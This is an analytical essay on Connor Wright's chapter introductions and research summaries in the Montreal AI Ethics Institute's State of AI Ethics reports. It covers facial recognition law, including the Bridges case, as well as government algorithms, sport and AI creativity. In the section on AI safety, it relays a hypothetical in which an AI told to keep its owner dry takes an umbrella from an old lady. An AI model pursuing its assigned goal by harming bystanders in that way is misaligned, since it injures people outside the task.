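# Connor Wright's Contributions to the State of AI Ethics Reports

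## How the reports were made and which parts Wright wrote

The State of AI Ethics Report is a series in which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), an international non-profit, summarises and comments on research and news about artificial intelligence (AI) and society. The first volume appeared in June 2020 and the seventh in November 2025. Abhishek Gupta, who founded the institute while working as a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, wrote the opening notes to the second through sixth volumes.

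Connor Wright had joined the team as a researcher by the second volume, in October 2020, and had become partnerships manager by the third. He grew up in South Africa and was studying philosophy at the University of Exeter when the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) published the sixth volume. In that volume, he said his main interest was the intersection of AI and Ubuntu, a Sub-Saharan African philosophy in which people are understood through their relations with others. He wrote chapter introductions, research summaries and one original article for the series, and later co-edited the seventh volume.

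The second volume, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), describes the institute as a research body that helps people understand the effects of AI on society and act on them. The third, the institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), shortens this to "democratizing AI ethics literacy", which roughly means giving people outside the field enough knowledge to judge the technology and take part in decisions about it. The institute published the reports for free, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit.

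Many of the works in the reports concern machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. In supervised learning, the data consists of examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat". In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the program looks for structure in them, for instance by grouping similar photographs. In his article for Volume 6, Wright instead tied labelled data to machine learning and unlabelled data to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In standard usage, deep learning can use either kind of data.

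### How a piece reached a volume

The team began each volume by choosing what to read. Gupta wrote in Volume 2 that it contained what his team had found most insightful and did not cover the whole field. In Volume 6 he wrote that the team had looked for pieces that deserved more attention than they usually got. Neither note gives a search method or a rule for inclusion. The space a subject takes up in a volume is therefore good evidence of what the staff thought worth reading, but not of how much research existed on it.

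The reports contain research summaries, which cover academic papers and policy documents under the heading "Go Deep", and article summaries, which cover news articles in a paragraph or two under "Go Wide". By Volume 6 the research summaries had a fairly settled format: an overview of a few sentences, an introduction, some short sections on the argument, and a closing part called "Between the lines" in which the summariser gives an opinion. The institute credits Gupta with the article summaries from Volume 3 on, and in Volume 6 he also used the closing label "Between the lines".

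Staff and outside contributors wrote the research summaries. Researchers occasionally summarised their own papers, as Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas did in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) and Jonas Schuett and Andrea Owe did in Volume 6. Wright's known summaries are all of other people's work.

The team then grouped the summaries into chapters, each with an introduction, often written by a guest. Adam Murray, a US diplomat who chaired an expert network on AI at the OECD, introduced the chapter on society in Volume 2. In Volume 6, Gupta wrote five of the nine introductions, guests wrote three, and Wright, the only other staff member to introduce a chapter, wrote one.

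The circle of contributors was fairly small. Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, introduced the geopolitics chapter of Volume 5 (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2021), which included a summary of a paper Ding had co-written. Kathy Baxter of the software company Salesforce introduced the last chapter of Volume 6, and Wright summarised Baxter's model for corporate ethics teams elsewhere in the same volume. Boston Consulting Group's data science arm and Borealis AI, which belongs to the Royal Bank of Canada, sponsored Volume 3, and people from the two companies wrote its foreword and two of its chapter introductions. Gupta said the support helped the institute keep its work open to all and pay its contributors fairly.

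"The Logic of Strategic Assets", which Ding co-wrote with Allan Dafoe, is about which goods a state should treat as strategic. A summary of it appeared in Volume 5 under "Geopolitics and AI", and a summary with the same title appeared in Volume 6 under "AI Design and Governance", this time with Wright's name above it.

### Wright's signed pieces

Starting with Volume 3, the institute credited research summaries to individuals. Those credits and one remark by Wright about his own work tie 21 pieces to him: 18 research summaries, two chapter introductions and one article. The table also has a 22nd row, for the Volume 5 printing of the summary on strategic assets, which is probably his.

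| Volume | Chapter | Page | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Privacy | 108 | Chapter introduction | Privacy |
| 3 | Privacy | 112 | Research summary | Facial recognition technology |
| 3 | Outside the Boxes | 152 | Research summary | AI in the US government |
| 3 | Outside the Boxes | 157 | Research summary | Science fiction in the teaching of AI ethics |
| 4 | Humans and Tech | 111 | Research summary | AI in the sports industry |
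| 4 | Privacy | 131 | Research summary | The privacy paradox |
| 4 | Outside the Boxes | 153 | Research summary | Governance by algorithms |
| 5 | Creativity and AI | 94 | Research summary | AI and music |
| 5 | Creativity and AI | 96 | Research summary | Fashion piracy and copyright |
| 5 | Geopolitics and AI | 127 | Research summary (probable) | Strategic assets |
| 6 | What we're thinking | 61 | Original article | "Welcome to AI", from a talk |
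| 6 | Analysis of the AI Ecosystem | 66 | Chapter introduction | What AI ethics involves |
| 6 | Analysis of the AI Ecosystem | 71 | Research summary | Anti-Blackness in the AI community |
| 6 | Analysis of the AI Ecosystem | 82 | Research summary | Values in national AI strategies |
| 6 | Bias | 123 | Research summary | A US standards agency's draft on bias |
| 6 | AI Design and Governance | 153 | Research summary | Experts' doubts about ethical AI design |
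| 6 | AI Design and Governance | 156 | Research summary | Strategic assets |
| 6 | AI Design and Governance | 164 | Research summary | A maturity model for company ethics |
| 6 | AI Design and Governance | 188 | Research summary | Trustworthy AI |
| 6 | Trends | 228 | Research summary | Machines as teammates |
| 6 | Trends | 229 | Research summary | Digital transformation and social theory |
| 6 | Outside the boxes | 268 | Research summary | AI ethics without ethics |

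The entries for Volumes 3 and 4 are complete, since the contents pages of those volumes list the summariser of every paper. Volume 3 has 28 research summaries, of which Wright wrote three, Alexandrine Royer seven and Gupta six. Wright also wrote three of the 31 in Volume 4. In the first eight chapters of Volume 6, he signed nine research summaries, as many as the outside contributor Angshuman Kaushik.

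The table may omit some of Wright's pieces in Volumes 5 and 6, because the contents pages of those volumes give titles and page numbers but not summarisers, who are credited above each piece. The last chapter of Volume 6 has ten research summaries. The table includes one of them, "You cannot have AI ethics without ethics", because Wright calls it "my research summary" in his introduction on page 66.

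The probable row is inferred from the fact that the institute reprinted some summaries. One on the ethics of algorithmic pricing appears in both Volume 4 and Volume 5, and one on AI in end-of-life care appears in both Volume 2 and Volume 3. A reprint of Wright's text on strategic assets therefore seems more likely than two people summarizing the same paper within a year.

Wright might have written two other summaries, but the evidence is weaker, based only on topic or phrasing, so the table leaves them out. One, in Volume 2, covers Sabelo Mhlambi's paper on Ubuntu as a framework for governing AI, a subject closely tied to Wright's interests. But the volume's contents page credits no summarisers, and Wright had fourteen colleagues on the team. The other, in Volume 6 (p. 209), covers algorithmic accountability in the public sector. Its closing comment begins with "For me", an opening Wright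 liked to use, but the piece names no summariser.

Volume 1 does not list Wright as an author. Volume 2 shows that he belonged to the team but not what he wrote. Author lists for whole volumes are a poor guide to who wrote each part because they include everyone who worked on the book. For example, Wright was on the team for Volume 3, but Marianna Ganapini, the institute's faculty director, wrote its introduction on misinformation. Small contributions to colleagues' writing also complicate attribution slightly. Masa Sweidan, writing in Volume 6 about AI in restaurant kitchens, thanks Wright for coining the term "Artificial Intellichef".

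It is harder to tell which opinions are Wright's than which texts he wrote. Volumes 2 to 6 each include a note that the summaries mix the original material with the staff's own insights. In Volume 6, most of Wright's own comments appear under "Between the lines", but he also adds some in the body of a summary, marked by "I believe" or "for me". Where no such marker appears, it is safest to assume that Wright is paraphrasing the summarised work.

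### How the priorities moved

The early volumes mostly organised their chapters by type of harm. Volume 2 covered bias and algorithmic injustice, disinformation, labour, privacy and risk, and had broader chapters on society and on the future of the field. In that volume, Gupta complained that misuse of technology was speeding up while work on solutions had moved at a "glacial" pace.

Volume 3 kept these subjects and moved discrimination to the front. It opened with an essay by the MIT researchers Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio on Google's December 2020 dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team. The researchers treat the dismissal, which Google called a resignation, as part of a centuries-old pattern of silencing Black women. Chapters on algorithmic injustice and on discrimination followed.

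By Volume 4, the reports no longer had a separate labour chapter. Gupta now saw growing agreement on principles for AI ethics and "tremendous progress" in putting them into practice. The lead chapter covered practical matters such as "ethics owners", the people inside technology companies who are responsible for ethics. Gupta also observed that privacy had been an important issue in every edition so far, though the next edition had no privacy chapter.

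That edition, Volume 5, turned to creativity, the environment and geopolitics, which Gupta considered underexplored. Readers had asked to hear more from the staff, so he added a chapter of original essays called "What we're thinking". Wright's summaries on music and fashion are in the creativity chapter, and his "Welcome to AI" appeared in the staff chapter of the next volume.

Volume 6 covered privacy, bias and social media again, but focused more on institutions and governance. Of its 47 research summaries, 17 are in the new chapter "AI Design and Governance", which Gupta estimated was about a sixth of the report. Another chapter covered laws and regulations, when the European Union, NATO and the United Nations agency UNESCO were all producing rules or strategies for AI. Privacy and social media had only summaries of news articles, with no research summaries.

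Wright's topics roughly follow those of the reports, with privacy in Volumes 3 and 4, the creative industries in Volume 5, and governance in Volume 6. Staff may have summarised what the next volume needed, so the shift doesn't necessarily reflect a change in his own interests.

### AI safety and alignment

AI safety and AI alignment, which each have a large literature, had a modest place throughout the reports. AI safety concerns preventing accidents and large-scale harm from AI systems, and AI alignment concerns making these systems pursue the goals people intend. No chapter in Volumes 2 to 6 has either as its title. The "Risk" chapter in Volume 2 leaned towards computer security, with research summaries on attacks that fool a trained model or increase its energy use. In Volume 3, Gupta summarised Will Hunt's paper "The Flight to Safety-Critical AI".

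Volume 4 came closest to the subject. Gupta summarised a paper by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania on AI safety, security and stability among great powers, and another on the abilities and limits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The volume also included a spotlight on Connor Leahy and Stella Biderman, leaders of EleutherAI, a research collective that builds openly available language models. In the opening note, Gupta names the difficulty of aligning AI with human values as one theme of the spotlights.

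In Volume 6, Robert de Neufville summarised his paper with Seth Baum on collective action. The paper covers races to build advanced AI, in which each developer has a reason to hurry, though all would be better off if everyone took care. Owe warned in another summary that even a well-designed artificial general intelligence, one with abilities as broad as a person's, could be catastrophic for animals if its designers had only humans in mind.

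Wright wrote none of these. The closest he comes is an example he relays in his summary on experts' doubts, in which an AI told to keep its owner dry takes an umbrella from an old lady in the street. The example illustrates the alignment problem, but Wright uses it to argue that AI is a tool without a moral compass.

### The criticism of a Western focus

Danit Gal, then a technology adviser at the United Nations, wrote the foreword to Volume 2. Gal praised the reports for avoiding hype, attending to what organisations do, and being free to read. Gal also wrote that the reports, like most work in the field, were "mostly Western-focused and facing", and called this a "glaring challenge". Gal blamed digital divides, the export of technology along colonial lines and closed-door conversations, and thought the problem too large for any one organisation to solve. About a page later, Gupta made a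 similar complaint about the field's discussions in general, but not about his own report.

Despite the criticism, Volume 2 gave the rest of the world some coverage. It summarised the Ubuntu paper, work on decolonial theory and a report from a Shanghai institute. Volume 3 had considerably more, with summaries on the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa, gig work in Africa, informal labour in the global South and machine translation for African languages. It also included a summary of a paper by Gal on approaches to AI ethics in East Asia, and an essay on whether the global South was ready for an "AI invasion". In Volume 4, the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, introduced the privacy chapter, and two summaries covered design for the global South and the limits of global inclusion. Wright signed none of these pieces in Volumes 3 and 4.

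Volume 5 added work on Mexico and the Middle East and notes from a meeting on AI ethics in the Asia-Pacific region. Volume 6 had an article on AI development in Vietnam, summaries on Ubuntu and on the roots of Japanese robotics, and the series' first contribution in Spanish.

The range of subjects widened after Gal wrote, but the perspective changed less. The historian Edward Higgs acknowledged that his opening essay in Volume 4 mostly reflected the history and ideas of the West. According to the unsigned summary on algorithmic accountability in Volume 6, the original report was limited to Europe and North America because too little policy and data existed for the global South. Gupta still found many conversations in AI ethics "quite Western-centric" when introducing the Vietnam article about fifteen months after Gal's foreword.

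## Privacy and facial recognition

Wright wrote his first chapter introduction for the privacy chapter of Volume 3, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in January 2021. The chapter has three research summaries, one by Wright, and 14 news summaries by Gupta.

Wright argues that a severe lack of control over personal data had almost come to seem normal. Governments and companies wanted new technology quickly, for public health or for profit, and gave privacy less priority. He thinks people cannot protect their data if they cannot see or understand how others use it. He praises the US city of Portland for banning facial recognition in public spaces, but adds that a ban still leaves privacy problems to solve. He suggests sandboxing, defence in depth and first-hand testimony to policymakers as ways forward.

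### What the introduction takes from the chapter

Most of the facts behind Wright's point about the pandemic come from the news summaries. One describes companies and researchers turning to surveillance work as they lose other income. In another, about software that detects face masks, Gupta warns that the public good can be used as a pretence for wider monitoring. Wright adds the claim that people had got used to losing control, but one item gives a reason to doubt it. In that item, Gupta mentions speculation that concerns about central storage and location tracking were why few people installed contact-tracing apps. If that is right, many people still cared enough about control to refuse the apps.

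Wright credits the chapter's item on voice phishing with the idea that users' own defences are among the most effective. The item is about callers who trick employees into giving away their passwords, and Gupta advises people to be aware of such tricks. An employee can learn to spot an impostor without knowing how companies use her data, so the step from awareness to intelligible data use is Wright's own.

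His example of US border crossings fits better. Gupta, summarizing an article about a US government audit, writes that passengers had little information about when officers were scanning their faces. Wright adds that passengers did not understand what happened to the images afterwards, a claim that is not in Gupta's summary.

The call for plain language and all three ways forward come from Gupta's summary of *Project Let's Talk Privacy*. The project's researchers turned three US privacy bills into prototypes of platform features and asked people what they thought. Wright names the three ways forward in half a sentence without explaining them. Sandboxing here means trying out a policy with the people it will affect and revising it as problems appear. Defence in depth is a cybersecurity principle in which several safeguards overlap, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. First-hand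 testimony means that policymakers hear directly from affected people.

He also calls India's planned data protection law a step in the right direction. Gupta is more worried in his summary. The law would require companies to store data in India, where the state might access it more easily, and no act of parliament defines the scope of the country's intelligence services.

### The scope of Portland's ban

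Wright writes that Portland banned "all" facial recognition in public spaces, but the chapter's two items on the city describe a narrower ban. In one, Gupta writes that the city restricts the technology in areas open to the public, with gaps in places such as public schools, which answer to other bodies. In the other, a developer was building a program to identify police officers who hid their names at protests. He asked whether the ban covered it and learned that it did not, because his use was private.

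The view that a ban leaves privacy problems unsolved is Wright's own conclusion, and these gaps support it. He gives no examples himself.

### One face against one, or against many

Wright's *Research summary* (2020) first appeared on the institute's website in September 2020 and was reprinted in Volume 3. The summary covers *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), an introductory paper by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an expert committee that the UK government set up to advise it on data and AI.

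Facial recognition software measures a face and turns the measurements into a list of numbers called a template. It then compares two templates and scores their similarity. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones.

Wright accurately explains the difference between verification and identification. In verification, the software compares a face with one stored template, as when someone unlocks a phone or goes through a passport gate. In identification, it compares a face with every template in a database, as when police look for wanted people in a crowd. Wright also notes that verification usually runs without human involvement, while a person normally checks the result of an identification. He mentions searches through millions of images, which do exist, but police lists can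 be much shorter. In the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the lists held 400 to 800 people.

The number of comparisons matters because each one is a chance to make a mistake. Suppose the software has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching any two people, and each comparison is independent of the others. Verification makes one comparison, so the chance of a false match is 0.001%. A search through 10,000 stored faces makes 10,000 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false match is

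1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If 1,000 people who are not in the database walked past the camera, about 95 would trigger a false match. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why software that works well on a phone can wrongly flag many people on a busy street.

Police trials had the same difficulty. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, set its system to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by wrongly. Since very few passers-by are on a watchlist, false matches can still outnumber true ones. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gives these results:

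| Outcome | Metropolitan Police, 2018–2019 | South Wales Police, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches by the software | 42 | 96 |
| Rejected by the operator | 16 | 56 |
| Lost in the crowd or not stopped | 4 | 13 |
| Wrongly stopped | 14 | 4 |
| Correctly stopped | 8 | 23 |

Operators caught many of the software's mistakes, but officers in London still stopped the wrong person 14 times out of 22, compared with 4 out of 27 in South Wales. Wright leaves these figures out, although they are better evidence of the risk than anything in his summary.

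### Accuracy and bias

Wright was struck by the point that an accurate system can still be biased. The arithmetic bears him out. If a system is right for 99% of people in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and for 79% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 79% = 98%.

A high average accuracy can hide an error rate of 21% for people in the smaller group, against 1% for the rest. It can also hide a useless system. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation points out that if 99% of passers-by are not on a watchlist, software that never matches anyone is 99% accurate.

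Wright's explanation of where bias comes from is less complete. He blames training data that lacks variety, and says that even 10 million images would not help if the faces were too alike. In the May 2020 version of its paper, the centre wrote that unrepresentative data "could partly" explain why many systems did worse on women and on Black and Asian people. It added that, even with unbiased software, who is falsely matched depends on who is on the watchlist and who walks past the camera. A force that compiles an unbalanced list, or always parks its van in the same neighbourhood, will spread the mistakes unevenly.

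He adds that private data collection will make bias worse, because companies collect what suits them. But companies also have a commercial reason to make their products work for everyone. The centre describes a Google contractor who paid Black people $5 for images of their faces so that the system would recognise them better. The contractor targeted homeless people and students and did not tell them what the images were for. In that case, the company's commercial interest gave it a reason to reduce bias, but it did so in a way that violated privacy. Wright's account does not account for this trade-off.

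Wright ends hopefully, noting that the technology can make busy police forces more efficient and that laws already govern it. He says the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both private and public uses. The rules for police work, however, are in a separate part of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 that implements a different EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive.

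### The South Wales Police case

Wright was first struck by the paper's discussion of the court case against South Wales Police. In his account, the civil liberties group Liberty sued the force, the Supreme Court found the technology lawful, and Liberty then won on appeal.

The claimant was in fact Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, supported by Liberty. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Bridges said the cameras had scanned his face twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. The software almost immediately deleted the data of people it did not match, but Bridges argued that scanning him at all interfered with his right to a private life.

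In the first ruling, the High Court's *R -v- The Chief Constable of South Wales Police and others* (2019), two judges in Cardiff dismissed his claim on every ground. Wright mistakenly attributes this ruling to the Supreme Court, which makes the sequence of rulings impossible because the Supreme Court is above the Court of Appeal. The May 2020 version of the paper names the High Court correctly. The mistake was already there in September 2020, and nobody corrected it for Volume 3.

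Bridges appealed on five grounds and won on three, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020):

- **Human rights.** Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 gives it effect in UK law. Any interference must have a clear enough legal basis. The judges found that officers had too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist.
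- **Data protection.** The force had written its impact assessment, a document that the Data Protection Act 2018 requires, on the assumption that it was not infringing Article 8. That made the assessment deficient.
- **Equality.** Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must consider whether their policies could discriminate. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

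Wright identifies the right three laws but misnames the second as the "Data Privacy Act". He does not mention the two grounds on which Bridges lost, one of which is important. The judges agreed with the High Court that the use of the cameras was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. They also noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but South Wales Police had broken the law by failing to check whether it was.

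Wright concludes that nobody has to accept the technology just because the authorities have adopted it. This is fair as encouragement to bring a legal challenge. In the chapter introduction he goes further and presents the case as proof that people need not "blindly adhere" to obligations to consent. But the judges required the police to have clearer rules and make better checks. They gave passers-by no right to refuse a scan, and Bridges did not win on the grounds that he had refused consent.

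### UK law in 2026

The Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy on live facial recognition in September 2024. Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker, challenged it. As the law firm CMS describes in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the software had misidentified Thompson as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

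Thompson and Carlo lost their challenge in April 2026, in Holgate and Farbey's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). According to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, the judges rejected the argument that the policy gave officers too much freedom over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. The claimants had alleged much the same defect that led to the South Wales scheme's defeat in court. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal would follow. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the claimants framed their challenge narrowly and that significant questions remain open.

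Police in England and Wales may therefore use live facial recognition if their policy is clear enough and they comply with human rights, data protection and equality law. No act of Parliament yet deals specifically with it. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, the government called the existing rules a "patchwork" and promised new ones. Police would have to use independently tested software, and could use it only where they believed wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. Shops and other businesses would get a separate legal code.

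These are still plans. On 17 November William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but noted that the government had not said how it would measure necessity and proportionality or whether the watchdog would have enough money. The bill had not yet reached Parliament.

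### Gary Smith and the privacy paradox

In Volume 4 of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's report, Wright summarised a paper by Gary Smith on AI and the privacy paradox. According to Wright, Smith argues that even our most private data are not private. Companies share data across websites and platforms, such as WhatsApp and Facebook, and can infer things that people never chose to reveal. Faster networks will make this easier. Smith's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of some 85 million Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge.

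Smith also compares the mobile phone to a loyalty card without the rewards. Users supply the data and most of the content that keeps social media interesting, but get nothing like the free coffee a café's regular customers earn.

The term "privacy paradox" usually refers to the observation that people say they worry about privacy but often do little to protect it. Sarah Grant uses it in this sense two summaries later in the volume. Her summary covers a 2017 survey of 1,008 people in Germany by Christoph Lutz and colleagues, who consider the evidence for this paradox weak. They found that people often felt powerless but did not think protecting themselves was entirely futile. Smith's version of the paradox concerns what companies can do no matter how careful users are.

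Wright takes up Smith's question of what happens to data when people die. He worries that a company could refuse to delete a dead person's data, and that deletion might be "a mere formality" once the data had helped to train a model. The second worry is justified, because deleting a record does not undo its effect on a trained model. He overstates the first when he writes that we would have "literally no control". Twelve EU countries protect the data of the dead, according to the summary after his, which covers a paper by the legal scholar Edina Harbinja. Since 2013, Google has also let users decide in advance who receives their data.

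In his closing comment, Wright writes that people need to own their data, a message he thinks Smith did not make clear enough. He means that people should control who gets access to their data and for what purpose, and he hopes businesses will encourage this. He doesn't explain how ownership would work. It would be of limited use against the problem Smith describes, because owning everything one has posted does not include owning what a company infers from it. Data about one person, such as messages and group photographs, often involves other people too.

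### Whether understanding gives control

Between the two volumes, Wright moves from making data use understandable to giving people control over it. Understanding helps people gain control when they have a real choice. For example, someone who understands an app's settings can change them or delete the app. Facial recognition in public places is a harder case, because the police can scan people's faces without their cooperation or knowledge.

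According to the Court of Appeal, South Wales Police announced deployments on social media, put up large notices around the cameras and handed out cards. The judges still thought it reasonable to suppose that many people did not know they had been scanned. Bridges said he had seen no signs before he came close to the van. Even if he had seen one in time, he could have avoided the cameras only by taking another street.

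The chapter that Wright introduced describes a similar problem at US border crossings, where some passengers knew about the scans and tried to opt out. Officials told them to expect delays and extra security checks, and there were often too few staff to process them by hand. Better leaflets would not have solved these problems. In the same chapter, Alexandrine Royer's summary on workplace surveillance describes employees who know that their employer is watching and start to conform in advance. Knowing about the surveillance without being able to refuse it may even reduce their freedom.

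Legal limits bind the organisation that holds the data, whether or not anyone reads a notice. In Gupta's summary, *Project Let's Talk Privacy* argues that companies and governments should carry the burden of upholding rights, rather than the people whose rights are at stake. Wright took several ideas from that summary but left this one out. He welcomes both Portland's ban and India's law, but spends more of his introduction on what the public needs to understand.

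The law also has weaknesses. A police force can have a lawful policy and still stop the wrong person, because the software makes mistakes and operators miss some of them. Enforcement depends on information too, because Bridges could not have sued over cameras he had never heard of, and his lawyers needed the force's impact assessment to show its flaws. Wright is right that people need to know how others use their data, but the rules on where police may put the cameras and whom they may look for matter more to a passer-by in Cardiff than a clearer sign.

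## Summaries on government, sport, music and fashion

In Volume 3 of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's report, Wright summarised a policy brief on the US federal government that dealt with kinds of AI other than facial recognition. In Volumes 4 and 5 he wrote more about business, covering search engines, online shops, sports data, music software and fashion design.

### Government that uses algorithms

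*AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) condenses a 122-page report commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises other federal agencies. A team of lawyers and computer scientists examined 142 agencies and studied some cases in depth. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, could use AI to narrow its search for insider trading, and the Food and Drug Administration used it to sift public complaints. The Office of Justice Programs had the most uses, with twelve.

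Wright leaves out nearly all of these examples and works through the brief's five main findings. He copies the figures correctly but changes what they measure:

| Figure | In the brief | In Wright's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Agencies that had experimented with AI | Agencies that had implemented AI |
| 12% | AI uses rated high in sophistication | Technologies equivalent to the private sector's |
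| 53% | Profiled AI uses built in-house | Agencies that used in-house systems |

Wright's versions of the first and last figures contradict each other. If 45% of the 142 agencies (about 64) had any AI, then 53% (about 75) cannot have had AI systems of their own. The 12% also does not measure the gap with the private sector, because the brief gives no matching score for companies.

He also concludes that in-house systems are "the way to go". Engstrom and colleagues think agency staff build tools better suited to the law and the agency's work. But the 53% figure measures only how often agencies built their own tools, and the brief does not settle how to weigh those tools against contractors' products.

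Wright is more accurate on the risk that large companies will game the government's models. A large company can hire computer scientists to work out what triggers an enforcement model and then avoid it. Small businesses cannot, so the model may flag them more often. Wright adds his own ending, which compares AI to a pen that could write either an adventure novel or a horror story. The brief addresses a more specific question, which is how far existing administrative law can hold agencies to account.

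Federal use of AI has since accelerated, but a few large agencies still dominate it, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

### Algorithms that govern

In Volume 4, Wright summarised Musiani's *Governance by algorithms* (2013), which distinguishes the governance of algorithms from governance by algorithms. In the first, institutions make rules for software; in the second, software orders what people see and do. An agency that uses a model to choose whom to investigate is still exercising its legal powers and has a duty to explain its decisions. Amazon has no such powers, but its recommendations influence what people buy every day.

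Musiani's article is partly an account of a 2013 conference at New York University. It discusses two examples and presents no new data. In the first, Google ranks pages by signals such as how many other pages link to them and how many people visit. The ranking then influences which pages people find, and so their later links and clicks. In the second, Amazon's program links products that the same customers tend to buy. If many buyers of one cookbook also bought another, the program recommends that other book to the next person who buys the original one.

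Wright explains both examples reasonably well, though he lists Firefox, a browser, among the search engines. He then argues that it is almost taboo to question an algorithm's decisions. He supports this with two of the six political dimensions of algorithms that Musiani takes from the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie. One is the "promise of objectivity", the presentation of software as impartial because it is technical. The other is "entanglement with practice", the idea that people change their habits to suit algorithms and fight political battles over them. Wright uses only the point about habits. The political battles are evidence against a taboo, as is Musiani's remark that Google's ranking algorithm had been widely examined.

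Wright also asks who is responsible if Amazon recommends something offensive, since neither the people who supplied the data nor the designer chose that recommendation. He considers whether the algorithm itself should count as an agent, and decides against it because an algorithm does not understand what it is doing. That seems right, but he overlooks the company, which chose to use the system, profits from it and can change it.

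### Sport and the human contribution

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reprinted in Volume 4, Wright summarised PwC's *Artificial Intelligence Application to the Sports Industry* (2019). Andrew Barlow and Sathesh Sriskandarajah wrote the report for PwC's Australian arm. They list uses of AI that teams, venues and broadcasters were trying out, and draw lessons from chess, the board game Go and Formula One. They also encourage clubs to think about the return on investment. They did not test any of the products, so the report is better evidence of what the industry hoped for than of what worked.

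Wright picks out the benefits for athletes, coaches and spectators, then asks whether people will still matter in sport. His main evidence is that the driver's share of a Formula One result fell from 30% in 1980 to 10% in 2014. He attributes these figures to a 2016 study by Mike Hanlon. PwC credits the research to a University of Sheffield team and dates the 10% figure to 2018. Wright's date fits the data better, because the Sheffield team modelled results from 1950 to 2014.

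He blames the fall on "new F1 tech", but the figures do not show this. The rest of the result depends on the car and the team, and so reflects money and all kinds of engineering. The idea that drivers matter little is also older than AI in racing. PwC quotes a 1970s team principal who compared drivers to interchangeable light bulbs.

Wright relays proposals to keep sport human and fair by capping technology and having it checked independently. He leaves out one of the report's better arguments for human officials. Barlow and Sriskandarajah doubt that fans want every decision to be perfect, since mistakes under pressure are part of the excitement. Wright wants to preserve human participation but gives little reason beyond fair competition.

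Wright also cites the more hopeful view of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee thought AI would help release human creativity. The match is also relevant to whether a machine can itself be creative, a question Wright took up a few months later.

### Wright's argument about creativity

Florian Koempel's *From the gut?* is a legal article on AI and music in the EU, the UK and the US. Koempel separates software that assists composers, for instance by supplying drum sequences, from software that generates music. He asks first whether developers may train a system on existing works, and then whether copyright protects what it generates. In his summary, Wright focuses on a more philosophical question, whether AI can create music at all, and says little about training.

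He continued in *Fashion piracy and artificial intelligence* (2021), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Heidi Härkönen. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute printed the two summaries one after the other in Volume 5. Together they make an argument in four steps:

1. A tool is not an author. If a composer or designer uses AI to help with a work, the human is the author. Authorship by AI only becomes an issue when the system generates the work itself.
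2. Producing is not the same as creating. Iamus, a system at the University of Málaga, can produce musical scores, but some people would say they lack feeling, a story and a social context.
3. Creating something requires originality. Without it, Wright writes, AI doesn't stand a chance of being called creative.
4. AI has not yet shown originality, because it depends on its training data. In fashion, it cannot think "outside of the data box".

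Wright concludes that AI does not yet merit copyright protection, although he thinks it is closer than it used to be.

Another study in the same chapter of Volume 5 shows that the first step is harder to apply than it looks. Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink asked people to tell human poems from poems by GPT-2, an early language model. In the first experiment, people were right only about half the time. In the second, they spotted machine poems more easily when the poems were drawn at random than when humans had selected them. Some of the machine's apparent skill came from the people who chose its best work. Similarly, a composer who generates a hundred tunes and keeps one is somewhere between using a tool and handing over the job.

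The second step leaves open whose feeling counts. A piece of music can move a listener even if its maker felt nothing. If the maker's own emotion is essential, neither better software nor originality would be enough. Wright notes this difficulty at the end of the music summary and leaves it unresolved.

### Whether labels matter

In the music summary, Wright concludes that AI creativity must come from unsupervised learning, because human guidance in supervised learning stifles it. Earlier he writes that supervised learning gives AI "much more autonomy" and is the most likely place to find creativity, but he probably meant "unsupervised", since only that fits his conclusion.

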